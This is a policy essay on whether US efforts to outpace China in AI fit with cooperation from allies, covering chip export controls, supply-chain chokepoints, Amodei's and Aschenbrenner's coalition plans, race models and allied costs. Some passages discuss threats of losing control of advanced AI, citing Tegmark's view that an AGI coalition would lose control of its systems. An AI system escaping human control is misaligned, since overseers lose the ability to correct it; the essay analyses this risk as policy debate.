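# Can the United States race China in AI and still cooperate with its allies?

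## What the question asks, and who controls which part of AI

The United States government treats artificial intelligence (AI) as a race with China. Since 2022 it has tried to stay ahead partly by building faster at home and partly by keeping the best chips, and the machines that make them, away from Chinese buyers. It can do neither alone. The machines used to make advanced AI chips come largely from the Netherlands and Japan, most of the specialised memory comes from South Korea, and a company in Taiwan makes the processors. American AI firms also look abroad for customers and capital. The US government therefore needs other governments to help it win a race whose stated goal is American dominance, which raises the question of why they would help.

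The events of one week in November 2026 show most of the difficulty of racing China while cooperating with allies. On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, as Radar Digital reported in *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The next day the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips. On 19 November President Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Trump's Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterward that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

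The United States can talk to a rival while organising a coalition against it, as it did for much of the Cold War. Cooperating with its partners is harder. They are not included when Trump and Xi meet, but what the two leaders agree can change the value of what the partners gave up to help.

### The official priority

The fullest statement of US policy is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which proposes more than 90 federal actions. It begins with a quotation from Trump, who calls it a national security imperative to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". In its opening passage, which Asia Times quotes, the plan compares AI with the space race and states that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

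The last of the plan's three parts deals with the rest of the world. In its online summary, the White House says the United States leads in data-centre construction, hardware performance and models, and proposes to turn that lead into "an enduring global alliance" while stopping adversaries from free-riding on it. The method is mostly commercial, with allies adopting the American AI stack (the chips, data centres, models, applications and standards needed to use AI). A country whose ministries and hospitals run on one supplier's stack will find it expensive to leave, which appeals to the supplier but worries the customer.

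The same part of the plan contains a threat. An export control is a government rule that forbids selling a technology to foreign buyers or sharing it with foreign nationals, or requires a license to do so. It works badly if someone else sells the same thing. *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey, 2023), a report for the US Congress, gives the two usual reasons for coordinating with allies. The target cannot buy the technology elsewhere, and American exporters do not lose out to foreign competitors. Selling a buyer what another country's suppliers may not sell is called backfilling. *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply*, published in War on the Rocks when the Biden administration was seeking allied support for its own controls, pointed out that the commercial incentive to backfill is strong.

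The Action Plan calls on allies to copy American export controls and not to backfill, which means selling China what the controls stop American firms from selling. Crowell & Moring's *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025) highlights two tools the plan proposes against allies that do backfill. The first, the secondary tariff, is a charge on a country's goods at the US border because of its dealings with a third country. The second, the foreign direct product rule, extends American export controls to goods made abroad with American technology. For example, if a factory in Japan uses American software or machines to make a product on the US list, its owner needs a US licence to ship that product to China, whatever Japanese law allows. The same plan also directs federal agencies to write a diplomatic plan for an "AI global alliance", as the law firm Davis Polk notes in *America's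 AI Action Plan Pillar 3*.

Later documents follow the same line. According to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026), the National Security Strategy offers a wider version of the bargain, in which allies that match US requests on defence spending and export controls get closer cooperation, including shared technology and preference in government purchasing. In June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which governs AI in the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and promised "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The memorandum mentions allies only once, in an order to the secretary of state to write a strategy for engaging them and sharing intelligence about foreign AI "as appropriate".

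Another clause of the memorandum is more relevant to the allies, though it does not mention them. Trump ordered the agencies to make sure that no company or adversary could disable, degrade or secretly alter an AI system that American forces depend on. Governments in Europe and Asia want much the same protection for themselves, possibly against the United States. They call it technological sovereignty, which means a state's ability to run essential technology without another state being able to switch it off.

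### One chip, five countries

The H200, a processor from the American company Nvidia, is a useful example because Bessent described it as the most advanced chip that Chinese buyers can get with a licence. Nvidia designs it in California, using software that comes mostly from American firms. Nvidia has no chip factories, so it sends the design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes chips that other companies design.

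The critical step in TSMC's chipmaking is lithography, in which machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with it. Zeiss in Germany makes the mirrors for these machines, and an ASML subsidiary in San Diego developed the light source, which gives the US government one of its legal powers over ASML.

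Japan's role is less well known and spread across more companies. Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat a wafer with light-sensitive resist before an EUV exposure and develop the resist afterwards. Japanese chemical firms make most of the resist, and the two largest makers of silicon wafers are also Japanese. American companies, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, supply many of the machines that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers.

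TSMC then builds the processor layer by layer over months. In 2025 it earned about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue, and its share of the most advanced processors is higher. It has begun making advanced chips in Arizona, but most of its leading-edge capacity is still in Taiwan.

A fast processor is of little use for AI if data reach it slowly, so the H200 has six stacks of memory chips, called high-bandwidth memory, beside its processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this memory. SK Hynix had more than half the market in 2025. The H200 then goes into a server and the server into a data centre, where American companies are strong again.

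Most of these steps are chokepoints, meaning that so few firms can perform them that the governments with authority over those firms can cut others off. If the Dutch government refuses ASML an export licence, for example, the buyer has no other supplier. The United States also has chokepoints in chip design, software and several kinds of machine, and the foreign direct product rule lets it use them to restrict goods made abroad. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) describes how the Commerce Department widened that rule in December 2024 and also placed controls on high-bandwidth memory. American officials could then restrict what South Korean companies sell to China.

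Because the dependence is mutual, nobody can freely use it as leverage. Each time the United States does so, it also gives the other side a reason to design products without American parts. The consultancy American Global Strategies warns in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* that broad controls push foreign firms to build alternative supply chains. It recommends narrow controls, coordinated with allies where possible.

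### How far ahead the United States is

The answer differs by layer. In frontier models, the most capable at a given time, the American lead at the end of 2026 is probably some months, though this is a rough judgement. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, which means their makers publish the trained parameters and anyone can run them without permission. American laboratories hold back stronger models than the ones they sell, so comparing public models may understate the American lead.

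China seems further behind in chips. Bessent said the Chinese were "probably many years behind" in building their own chip stack, but he gave no measurement and was defending his own government's restrictions at the time. American Global Strategies, however, expects that China could have an AI stack fit for export within a few years.

If both rough estimates are right, the thin American lead in models makes Washington more dependent on its allies. One good Chinese release could shrink a lead of some months. The hardware lead is more durable, and it is the part of the American lead that depends most on Dutch, Japanese, South Korean and Taiwanese firms.

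Models and chips are also only part of what US officials mean by winning. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, named three fronts in remarks that appear in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*: innovation, market share and supply chains. The United States could have the best model and still lose on market share if most of the world settled for a Chinese one that was free and good enough. Allies matter on this front as customers, who are harder to command than suppliers.

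### What the partners have promised, in law

"Allies" is a loose word here because the partners have quite different legal relationships with the United States. A threat or promise that works on one may mean little to another.

| Partner | Defence tie to the United States | Who decides on trade and exports |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | NATO member since 1949 | The Dutch government licenses exports; the EU sets tariffs |
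| European Union | None as a body, though most members are in NATO | The European Commission negotiates trade for all 27 states and enforces EU digital rules |
| Japan | Bilateral security treaty of 1960 | The Japanese government |
| South Korea | Mutual defence treaty of 1953 | The South Korean government |
| Taiwan | No treaty since 1980; a US law of 1979 provides for arms sales but does not promise to fight | Taiwan's government, which deals with Washington through unofficial offices |

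None of the treaties requires an ally to copy American export controls. The Dutch case is the most awkward for US negotiators because the Dutch government licenses ASML's exports, while the EU negotiates tariffs, so the Dutch cannot trade a concession on ASML's machines for a lower tariff of their own.

A willing government may also lack the legal power to act. According to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, neither the Netherlands nor Japan can impose controls alone on goods that are not on the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists. The arrangement is a group of 42 states, including Russia, that agree by consensus on lists of sensitive exports. CSIS probably overstates the limit, since both governments have restricted their toolmakers, partly under American pressure. But the limit helps explain why they prefer to act quietly and with others.

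Taiwan performs the step that is hardest to replace, but it has the weakest formal claim to American protection. The United States does not recognise it as a state, and many international bodies exclude it. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026) lists the EU, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea among the members of the US supply-chain coalition, but not Taiwan.

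### Three meanings of "compatible"

People who disagree about whether the AI race is compatible with alliances are often answering different questions.

Some mean that the United States needs allied help to keep its lead. The H200's supply chain largely shows that it does today. The Cipher Brief's *Winning the Innovation Race*, an opinion piece, argues that the United States also needs allies as buyers, because sales to them lower the cost of American technology and spread American standards. This need is not evidence that allies will help, and it could shrink. The Action Plan also includes a programme to restore chipmaking in the United States, and if it succeeds, Washington will have less reason to care what its partners think.

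Others mean that allied governments do in fact cooperate. The evidence on this is the licences those governments have refused, the money they have committed and the declarations they have signed. Signatures and compliance under threat are easy to overinterpret. Signing a declaration takes little effort, and a government that restricts its exporters because it fears a tariff is cooperating but has not necessarily accepted the policy.

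The hardest claim to defend is that allies will keep cooperating on these terms, and Scott (2025) doubts it in *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance*. Two weeks after the Action Plan appeared, he wrote that officials in close US allies were talking openly of decoupling from America on AI, and he described new public funding for home-grown AI in the EU. The EU's commissioner for technology, Henna Virkkunen, had told the European Parliament that for European firms "the most important perspective is tech sovereignty". Scott also grants that most foreign policymakers still want to work with the Americans. Allies that talk of decoupling are still far from having a working substitute for Nvidia or TSMC.

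There is a serious argument that allies could complain for decades and still stay with the United States. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan live next to China and rely on American arms, and no partner can soon replace the American parts of the AI stack. Whether they stay probably depends on how the burdens on them build up and whether each round of pressure makes leaving look worth the losses. Pressure that secures compliance this year can cause an ally to leave ten years later, so compliance now is only weak evidence that cooperation will last.

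Four questions help apply these claims to particular disputes. What did Washington want? What did the ally give or pay, in lost sales, investment, tariffs or changes to its own law? Did American officials negotiate the terms with the ally or just announce them? And did the ally stay aligned, hedge or refuse? An ally that hedges does what the Americans ask while paying for a way to manage without them. Hedging is the answer to watch for, because Washington can mistake it for loyalty.

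## The proposal that democracies win the race together

Some supporters of the race think it conflicts with alliances much less than it seems to, because allies can join it. They argue that the United States needs its partners' help to build a lead over China, and that the lead then gives those partners a reason to remain allied. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, has set out the most detailed version of this argument in essays written between 2024 and 2026.

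### Amodei's entente

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei hopes that AI will cure diseases and end much poverty, but he sees no strong reason to expect it to favour democracy. It could just as easily help a government spy on its people. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when "powerful AI" arrives, his term for systems more capable than experts in most fields. He proposes an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies secures a decisive lead in AI and then bargains with rivals from a position of strength. He took the name from a forthcoming paper by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute.

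The coalition would begin by securing its supply chain, building AI quickly and keeping chips and chipmaking machines from its adversaries. It would then use its lead to gain military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. The carrot would be a share in the benefits of AI for any country that supports the coalition. He compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology with other countries. As more countries accepted, the remaining rivals would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and taking the same deal. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, an article in the Journal of Political Risk, identifies the carrot as the new part of the plan, since the United States had already begun to deny China chips.

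In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei estimates that China is several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity, and he expects powerful AI to arrive within those years. He does not think denying China these chips can work for longer than that, because Chinese firms will eventually make their own. But democracies could use some of that time to build AI more carefully and still finish first. Because the lead is so short, one ally that keeps selling China chipmaking machines could erase much of it.

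Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) gives the fullest answer to why allies would help. It proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely with each other and deny them to outsiders. They would also defend each other against hostile AI, coordinate their safety rules and speed up approval of each other's AI-designed drugs. In return, they would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. The coalition would start with democracies and later admit less like-minded countries that meet its standards, and Amodei says each state would keep full authority over its own affairs. He does not explain who would decide which sales to ban when members disagree.

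This is a more generous offer than the AI Action Plan's, which comes with the threat of tariffs. Amodei also rejects a commercial argument popular in Washington, that selling chips to China would spread the American "tech stack". He compares this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. His company, Anthropic, has no such objection to selling American AI to everyone else. Its May 2026 policy paper *2028* describes a cycle in which a large AI lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, new partners enlarge the market for American AI, and the larger market extends the lead.

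Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they close the remaining gaps in the controls. It estimates that the current lead is at least several months. It also cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these controls, which would hold back its Chinese competitors. That doesn't make its argument wrong, but it offers little evidence for its forecast that a lead would attract partners.

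### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a similar plan in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a few months before Amodei's first essay. He focuses on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and sees higher military stakes and a larger role for government than Amodei does. He expects the US government to take charge of the leading laboratories in something like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb.

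In the chapter *the free world must prevail*, he illustrates the stakes with the Gulf War of 1991. The American-led coalition was roughly 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq in military technology. It lost 292 people, while he puts Iraqi deaths between 20,000 and 50,000. He argues that if superintelligence fits a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive.

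Aschenbrenner wants two circles of partners. The inner one would resemble the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact of 1943 in which Britain and the United States pooled their work on the atomic bomb. He would bring in Britain for its AI researchers, Japan and South Korea for the chip supply chain, and NATO members for their industry. He thinks these allies would also act as a check on how the United States used superintelligence. The outer circle would include non-democracies. Its members would give up their own superintelligence projects in exchange for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the coalition would not use superintelligence to attack them.

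Like Amodei, Aschenbrenner wants the lead partly for safety. A government two years ahead could pause development for six months to check that it still controlled its systems, while one two months ahead probably would not dare. He would offer China a deal only once the United States was clearly going to win.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the essay's predictions in 2026 and found them more accurate on computing and energy than on political coalitions. Washington had loosened its export controls, whereas Aschenbrenner expected a frightened government to tighten them. A US-led supply-chain coalition, Pax Silica, now exists, but it is far from the pooled project he had in mind.

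### What a lead buys in a race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is older than both essays and gives a mathematical model of the idea that a lead lets a team take more care over safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a capability, *c*, by chance and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise, there is a disaster and everyone gets a payoff of 0.

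A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a team that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* is 0, but finds losing as bad as the disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − *d*. If it stays behind, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is better for the follower whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. The highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake is therefore *d*/*e*, or 1 if *d*/*e* is greater than 1.

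With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader can sustain a safety level of only 0.2, which means a disaster four times in five. Doubling the lead to 0.4 doubles that safety level, so the model supports Amodei's argument for a buffer. But halving the enmity has the same effect. A coalition that doubled its lead by cutting off its rival's chips would be no safer than before if doing so also doubled the enmity.

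Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams can raise the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. This favours pooling allied efforts, provided the allies act as one team. American laboratories currently race each other as well as China's. Aschenbrenner would merge the American laboratories, and Amodei would put them under common rules. Less intuitively, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

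The model leaves out most of what makes alliances difficult. Teams cannot sign agreements, sabotage each other or withhold parts, and no team owes its capability to anyone else. But much of the United States' capability (*c*) comes from ASML, TSMC and SK Hynix, and governments that did not choose the race can take some of it away. The model also leaves out allies that would prefer an American win to a Chinese one but do not want to lose their independence to either country.

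### Why critics expect the plan to fail

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the entente would fail even if the allies stayed loyal. In *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), he calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can. Tegmark argues that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so a coalition that built it first would lose control of it, and both the coalition and the Chinese government would lose.

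He proposes that the United States and China each adopt safety standards at home out of self-interest, since neither government wants to lose power to a machine. They could still compete over AI tools that people know how to control. His disagreement with Amodei is partly about how long the control problem will take to solve, which nobody can reliably estimate. The buffer would help a great deal if a year or two of extra care is enough, but even the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for would not help much if the problem takes twenty years.

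In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang are more worried about what the losing side would do before it lost. They expect that a state that saw a rival about to gain permanent dominance would sabotage the attempt. It might begin with spying and cyberattacks on the rival's training runs and go as far as bombing data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think governments should plan around it. They object to the bid for dominance, not to competition as such, and they support tight control over where advanced chips go.

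Aschenbrenner largely accepts the danger. He writes that states will have a strong incentive to disable enemy computing clusters before a rival gains a permanent lead, and he proposes the deal with China partly to prevent such attacks. But the offer would be hard to time, because it has to come after China knows it has lost and before it decides to attack. The allies have a particular interest in preventing an attack because some of the obvious targets would be on their territory, such as TSMC's factories in Taiwan, which are well within range of Chinese missiles.

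*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the assumptions used to justify a race are reasons to avoid one. People who favour racing usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this. If so, the paper argues, a rival would have reason to go to war to avoid losing, the racers would have reason to neglect control of their own systems, and the winner would hold enough power to threaten democracy at home. It concludes that both sides should want an agreement. Futerman had earlier argued, in *Against Aschenbrenner*, that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps bring it about.

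The magazine Current Affairs objects to Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, and points to recent American military action against other countries. Amodei also worries about abuse by democratic governments, and he wants firm limits on domestic surveillance and propaganda. But the United States, as the coalition's strongest member, would be the hardest to hold to those limits, and allies that depend on American chips are poorly placed to enforce them.

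### The replies

Proponents mainly reply that the critics have no workable alternative. Amodei writes that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he sees no means of enforcement that could persuade them to stop. He accepts that his own plan, to stay ahead of China while guarding against one's own systems, may fail. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said "it may be futile, it may not work out".

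Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty "fanciful" and contrasts AI with nuclear arms control. In the 1980s the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals because each still had thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more gained very little. If a few months' lead in AI brings decisive power, a country that cheats for a few months gains that power. This is a serious objection, and answering it depends mostly on verification, which means checking by inspection or technical means that the parties are keeping an agreement.

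The claim that China would carry on regardless is weaker, partly because of Anthropic's own evidence. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories stay close by using American chips, some of them smuggled, and by training on the outputs of American models. If that is right, a slowdown in the United States would slow the Chinese laboratories too, since they would have less to copy. They probably wouldn't stop, but the argument for racing usually treats China's pace as fixed, when it depends partly on America's.

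### When restraint pays

Much of this dispute is about which game the two governments are playing. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only if both take part, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to cooperate if the other will. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a problem of this kind, which they call a trust dilemma. The following payoffs are made up for illustration, and the American payoff comes first in each pair.

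| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. The United States has an expected payoff of 4*p* if it also holds back, and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it races. Holding back is better only when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so *p* must be more than 2/3. A government that put the chance of Chinese restraint at 60 per cent should therefore race, even though both sides like mutual restraint best.

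The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs. If Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are right about sabotage, and this makes racing worth one point less whatever the other side does, the threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3. If Aschenbrenner is right that a lone racer gains decisive power, racing against a restrained rival might be worth 5 points instead of 3. Racing is then better whatever China does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Trust alone cannot solve a prisoner's dilemma, so an agreement would have to make cheating less rewarding, by catching it early or punishing it.

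A coalition of allies could change the result in either direction. Allies that control the chip supply could help detect a secret project and cut off its chips, which would reduce the gain from cheating. But if the Chinese government sees a coalition openly formed to beat it, *p* probably falls. Adversaries have sometimes worked together when they faced a bigger threat. *The Coalition*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants an international halt to the most dangerous AI development, compares its proposed agreement to military coalitions between rivals. The comparison works only if the US and Chinese governments come to fear uncontrolled AI more than each other.

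### What an ally has to fear

The two-player game also treats "the United States" as if it included the Netherlands and South Korea. The political scientist Glenn Snyder described the ally's side of the problem in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984). An ally fears abandonment, where its partner leaves or fails to help when needed, and entrapment, where its partner drags it into a conflict over interests it does not share. Reducing one fear tends to increase the other. A state that commits firmly to its partner is less likely to be abandoned, but it has less freedom to stay out of the partner's quarrels.

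South Korea faces a kind of entrapment if its government matches every American control, because its memory makers lose Chinese sales and China may retaliate, as it did against South Korean businesses after Seoul agreed in 2016 to host an American missile-defence system. If South Korea refuses, it risks tariffs and perhaps a weaker American commitment to defend it against the North. An ally can also be abandoned if Washington switches off AI that it depends on. The US ban on foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 made that worry more concrete.

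America's allies worry more about entrapment when Washington takes a harder line on China, but when Trump negotiates with Xi, they worry that he will trade away the controls for which they gave up sales. A policy that calms both fears is hard to find, although consulting allies before changing course would probably help.

Abandonment is the more familiar fear in security policy at the moment. In *Nuclear Proliferation Will Haunt 'America First'*, Panda, Narang and Vaddi (2025) point out that Poland's prime minister and both major South Korean parties had openly raised the possibility of nuclear weapons for their countries, and attribute this to changes in Washington. A state that considers building its own bomb because it doubts American protection may well want its own AI for the same reason.

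Aschenbrenner's model for an allied AI project, the Quebec Agreement, is also a warning that an ally can be abandoned. In 1943 Britain and the United States promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Three years later Congress passed a law that ended most nuclear sharing, even with Britain. The British gave up their right of consent in 1948. They hedged by building their own bomb at great expense, and tested it in 1952. The pact did not give Britain a lasting check on American power, but Britain stayed in the alliance throughout, and full nuclear cooperation resumed in 1958.

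### Would they join?

The entente depends on allies wanting to follow an American lead, and polls give mixed evidence on that. The Pew Research Center found that favourable views of the United States fell by about 15 percentage points in both Japan and South Korea between 2024 and 2025. More than half in each country still had a favourable view, and large majorities named the United States as their country's most important ally. In the Netherlands, where ASML is based, fewer than a third had a favourable view.

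The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, asks a more useful question because it separates whether Europeans like the United States from whether they need it. In its polling in late 2024, about half of the Europeans surveyed described the United States as a "necessary partner", while only about a fifth called it an ally that shared their interests and values. In results published in January 2026, the share of EU citizens who called it an ally had fallen to 16 per cent, and 20 per cent saw it as a rival or an enemy. People can support cooperation with a necessary partner while wanting to depend on it less.

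Amodei's carrot is meant for a wider group of countries, where opinion is closely divided between China and the United States. The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore surveys officials, academics and business people across Southeast Asia, and asks which side their region should choose if it had to align with one of them. In 2024, 50.5 per cent chose China, but in 2025, 52.3 per cent chose the United States. Such small majorities could easily change again, and the question forces a choice that most governments in the region are trying to avoid.

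None of these polls asked about joining an AI coalition, and governments, not voters, decide on export licences. In 2025, however, Pew asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. On those numbers, people abroad would be more likely to support an alliance of democracies if the United States did not write all of its rules.

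## Controls on chipmaking machines: the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea

Export licences show what foreign governments will give up for the United States, which polls of public opinion abroad don't measure. The longest record is for chipmaking machines, which American officials have pressed the Dutch government since 2018 to keep from China.

### One machine, then many

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine, worth about 150 million dollars, to a Chinese chipmaker. American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves, but US law generally covered a foreign-made product bound for China only if controlled American parts made up more than 25 per cent of its value. The machine fell below that threshold, so the officials had to persuade the Dutch to stop the sale. When Prime Minister Mark Rutte visited Washington in July 2019, they gave him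 an intelligence report on what China might gain from the technology. His government did not renew the licence, and ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

ASML kept selling China its older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best of these are immersion machines, which hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the pattern. Chipmakers can use them to make quite advanced chips by printing each layer in several passes, although this costs more and spoils more chips. Once Chinese firms could not buy EUV machines, the dispute shifted to immersion DUV.

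On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration, acting alone, required licences for American tools going to Chinese factories that made advanced processors or memory. It also barred American citizens and permanent residents from supporting those factories without permission. American toolmakers pulled out their engineers within days, and one of them, Lam Research, told investors it expected to lose 2 to 2.5 billion dollars in sales in 2023. ASML and Tokyo Electron had to keep their American staff away from the work but could go on selling most of their machines.

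### Why one country's controls leak

A hypothetical example shows why the Biden administration needed the allies. Suppose American firms supply 40 per cent of the tools a Chinese chipmaker needs, Dutch and Japanese firms supply another 40 per cent, and Chinese firms supply the rest. If the United States bans its own sales and other suppliers replace three quarters of the lost tools, the chipmaker loses a quarter of 40 per cent, or 10 per cent of its supply.

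In general, the loss is *s*(1 − *r*), where *s* is the share of supply that the ban covers and *r* is the fraction of it that other suppliers can replace. The American firms lose all 40 points of their sales, and 30 go to their competitors.

Allies can help by refusing to replace the American machines that China can no longer buy, while still selling what they sold before. Only Chinese toolmakers could then fill the gap. Allies can also go further and ban sales of their own machines. The table assumes Chinese toolmakers could replace a quarter of whatever the ban covers.

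| Policy | Supply under the ban | Fraction replaced | Supply lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States bans its tools and allies backfill | 40% | 3/4 | 10% |
| The United States bans its tools and allies do not backfill | 40% | 1/4 | 30% |
| The United States and its allies all ban their tools | 80% | 1/4 | 60% |

Chipmaking tools are not interchangeable, although the formula treats them as if they were. A factory with every etching tool it needs but no lithography machine cannot make chips, so banning one irreplaceable tool can do more than banning half of the others. This is why ASML gets so much more attention than its market share would suggest. The fraction *r* also grows as Chinese toolmakers improve. If they learned to replace 60 per cent of the banned tools in the last row, the loss would fall from 60 per cent to 32 per cent.

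### What the Dutch and Japanese agreed to

Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding with the Biden administration in Washington in January 2023. None of the three governments published the terms. Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced immersion machines in September. Neither rule named China. The Dutch government told parliament in 2024 that its policy was neutral between countries and tried to distort the market as little as possible.

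The Dutch rule left out two older immersion machines that Chinese factories could also use to make advanced chips. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department claimed authority over shipments of these models to advanced Chinese factories if the machines contained any American parts at all. The Dutch government objected to this kind of claim, but in September 2024 it put the same two models under its own licensing, so exporters needed a Dutch licence instead of an American one.

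In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to many more chipmaking machines. It exempted more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls. South Korea had not joined the 2023 understanding and got no exemption, so its toolmakers came under the American rule. The exemption rewarded the Dutch and Japanese for cooperating, but it also showed them that the Commerce Department could apply the rule to them later.

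By this point the Dutch and Japanese governments had aligned with the United States, though slowly and on narrower terms than it wanted. The threat of unilateral American controls was part of the negotiations, and it is hard to tell how much of the result came from that threat and how much from the two governments' own worries about China.

### What it cost them

ASML's sales to China rose during the first two years of the controls, from about 14 per cent of its revenue in 2022 to 26 per cent in 2023 and 36 per cent in 2024. Chinese firms were buying machines before the next round of rules, and building many factories for less advanced chips, which the rules mostly did not restrict. China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from about a quarter in the year to March 2023 to nearly half in the spring of 2024, then fell to about a third by early 2025.

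ASML's figure has since fallen too. A member of the Dutch parliament put China's share at 33 per cent for 2025, in a question that the government answered in 2026. ASML expects about 20 per cent for 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

ASML's revenue need not fall with China's share of its sales, because the AI boom has created plenty of other buyers. The company sold 32.7 billion euros' worth of machines and services in 2025. The investment research firm Morningstar estimates that a stricter US law could threaten 5 to 7 billion euros of Chinese sales, but says ASML could make up most of them elsewhere (cited in ABC News, *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban*, 2026). That would be harder in a slump, and in past slumps Chinese orders have helped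 pay for ASML's research. In the RAND report *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, Giambertoni (2026) considers the controls necessary but warns of this pressure on research revenue.

Chinese retaliation has been harder to predict than lost sales. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its rule, China announced that exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in some specialised chips and in military optics, would require licences. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium and 60 per cent of its germanium, according to the Oxford Semiconductor Conference (2026). In October 2025 China went further and claimed authority over foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, a rule that closely resembled the American one. After Trump met Xi that month, China suspended the rule for a year.

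In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips based in Nijmegen. American officials had earlier told Dutch diplomats that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to escape US restrictions, although the Dutch government said it acted for its own reasons. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and European carmakers began to run short of chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Although the dispute didn't involve lithography, it showed how quickly China could hurt industries that had no part in it.

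### South Korean factories in China

South Korea has a different problem, because its companies own chip factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory, which stores data, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes DRAM, the working memory in computers, in Wuxi and flash memory in Dalian. When the controls began, Xi'an produced more than a third of Samsung's flash memory and Wuxi about 40 per cent of SK Hynix's DRAM, by most estimates. These factories need a steady supply of American tools and spare parts.

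The October 2022 rules would have cut much of that supply. The Commerce Department therefore gave both companies a one-year exemption. In October 2023 it made the permission open-ended by naming their factories "validated end users", which let the companies import approved American tools without applying for a licence each time.

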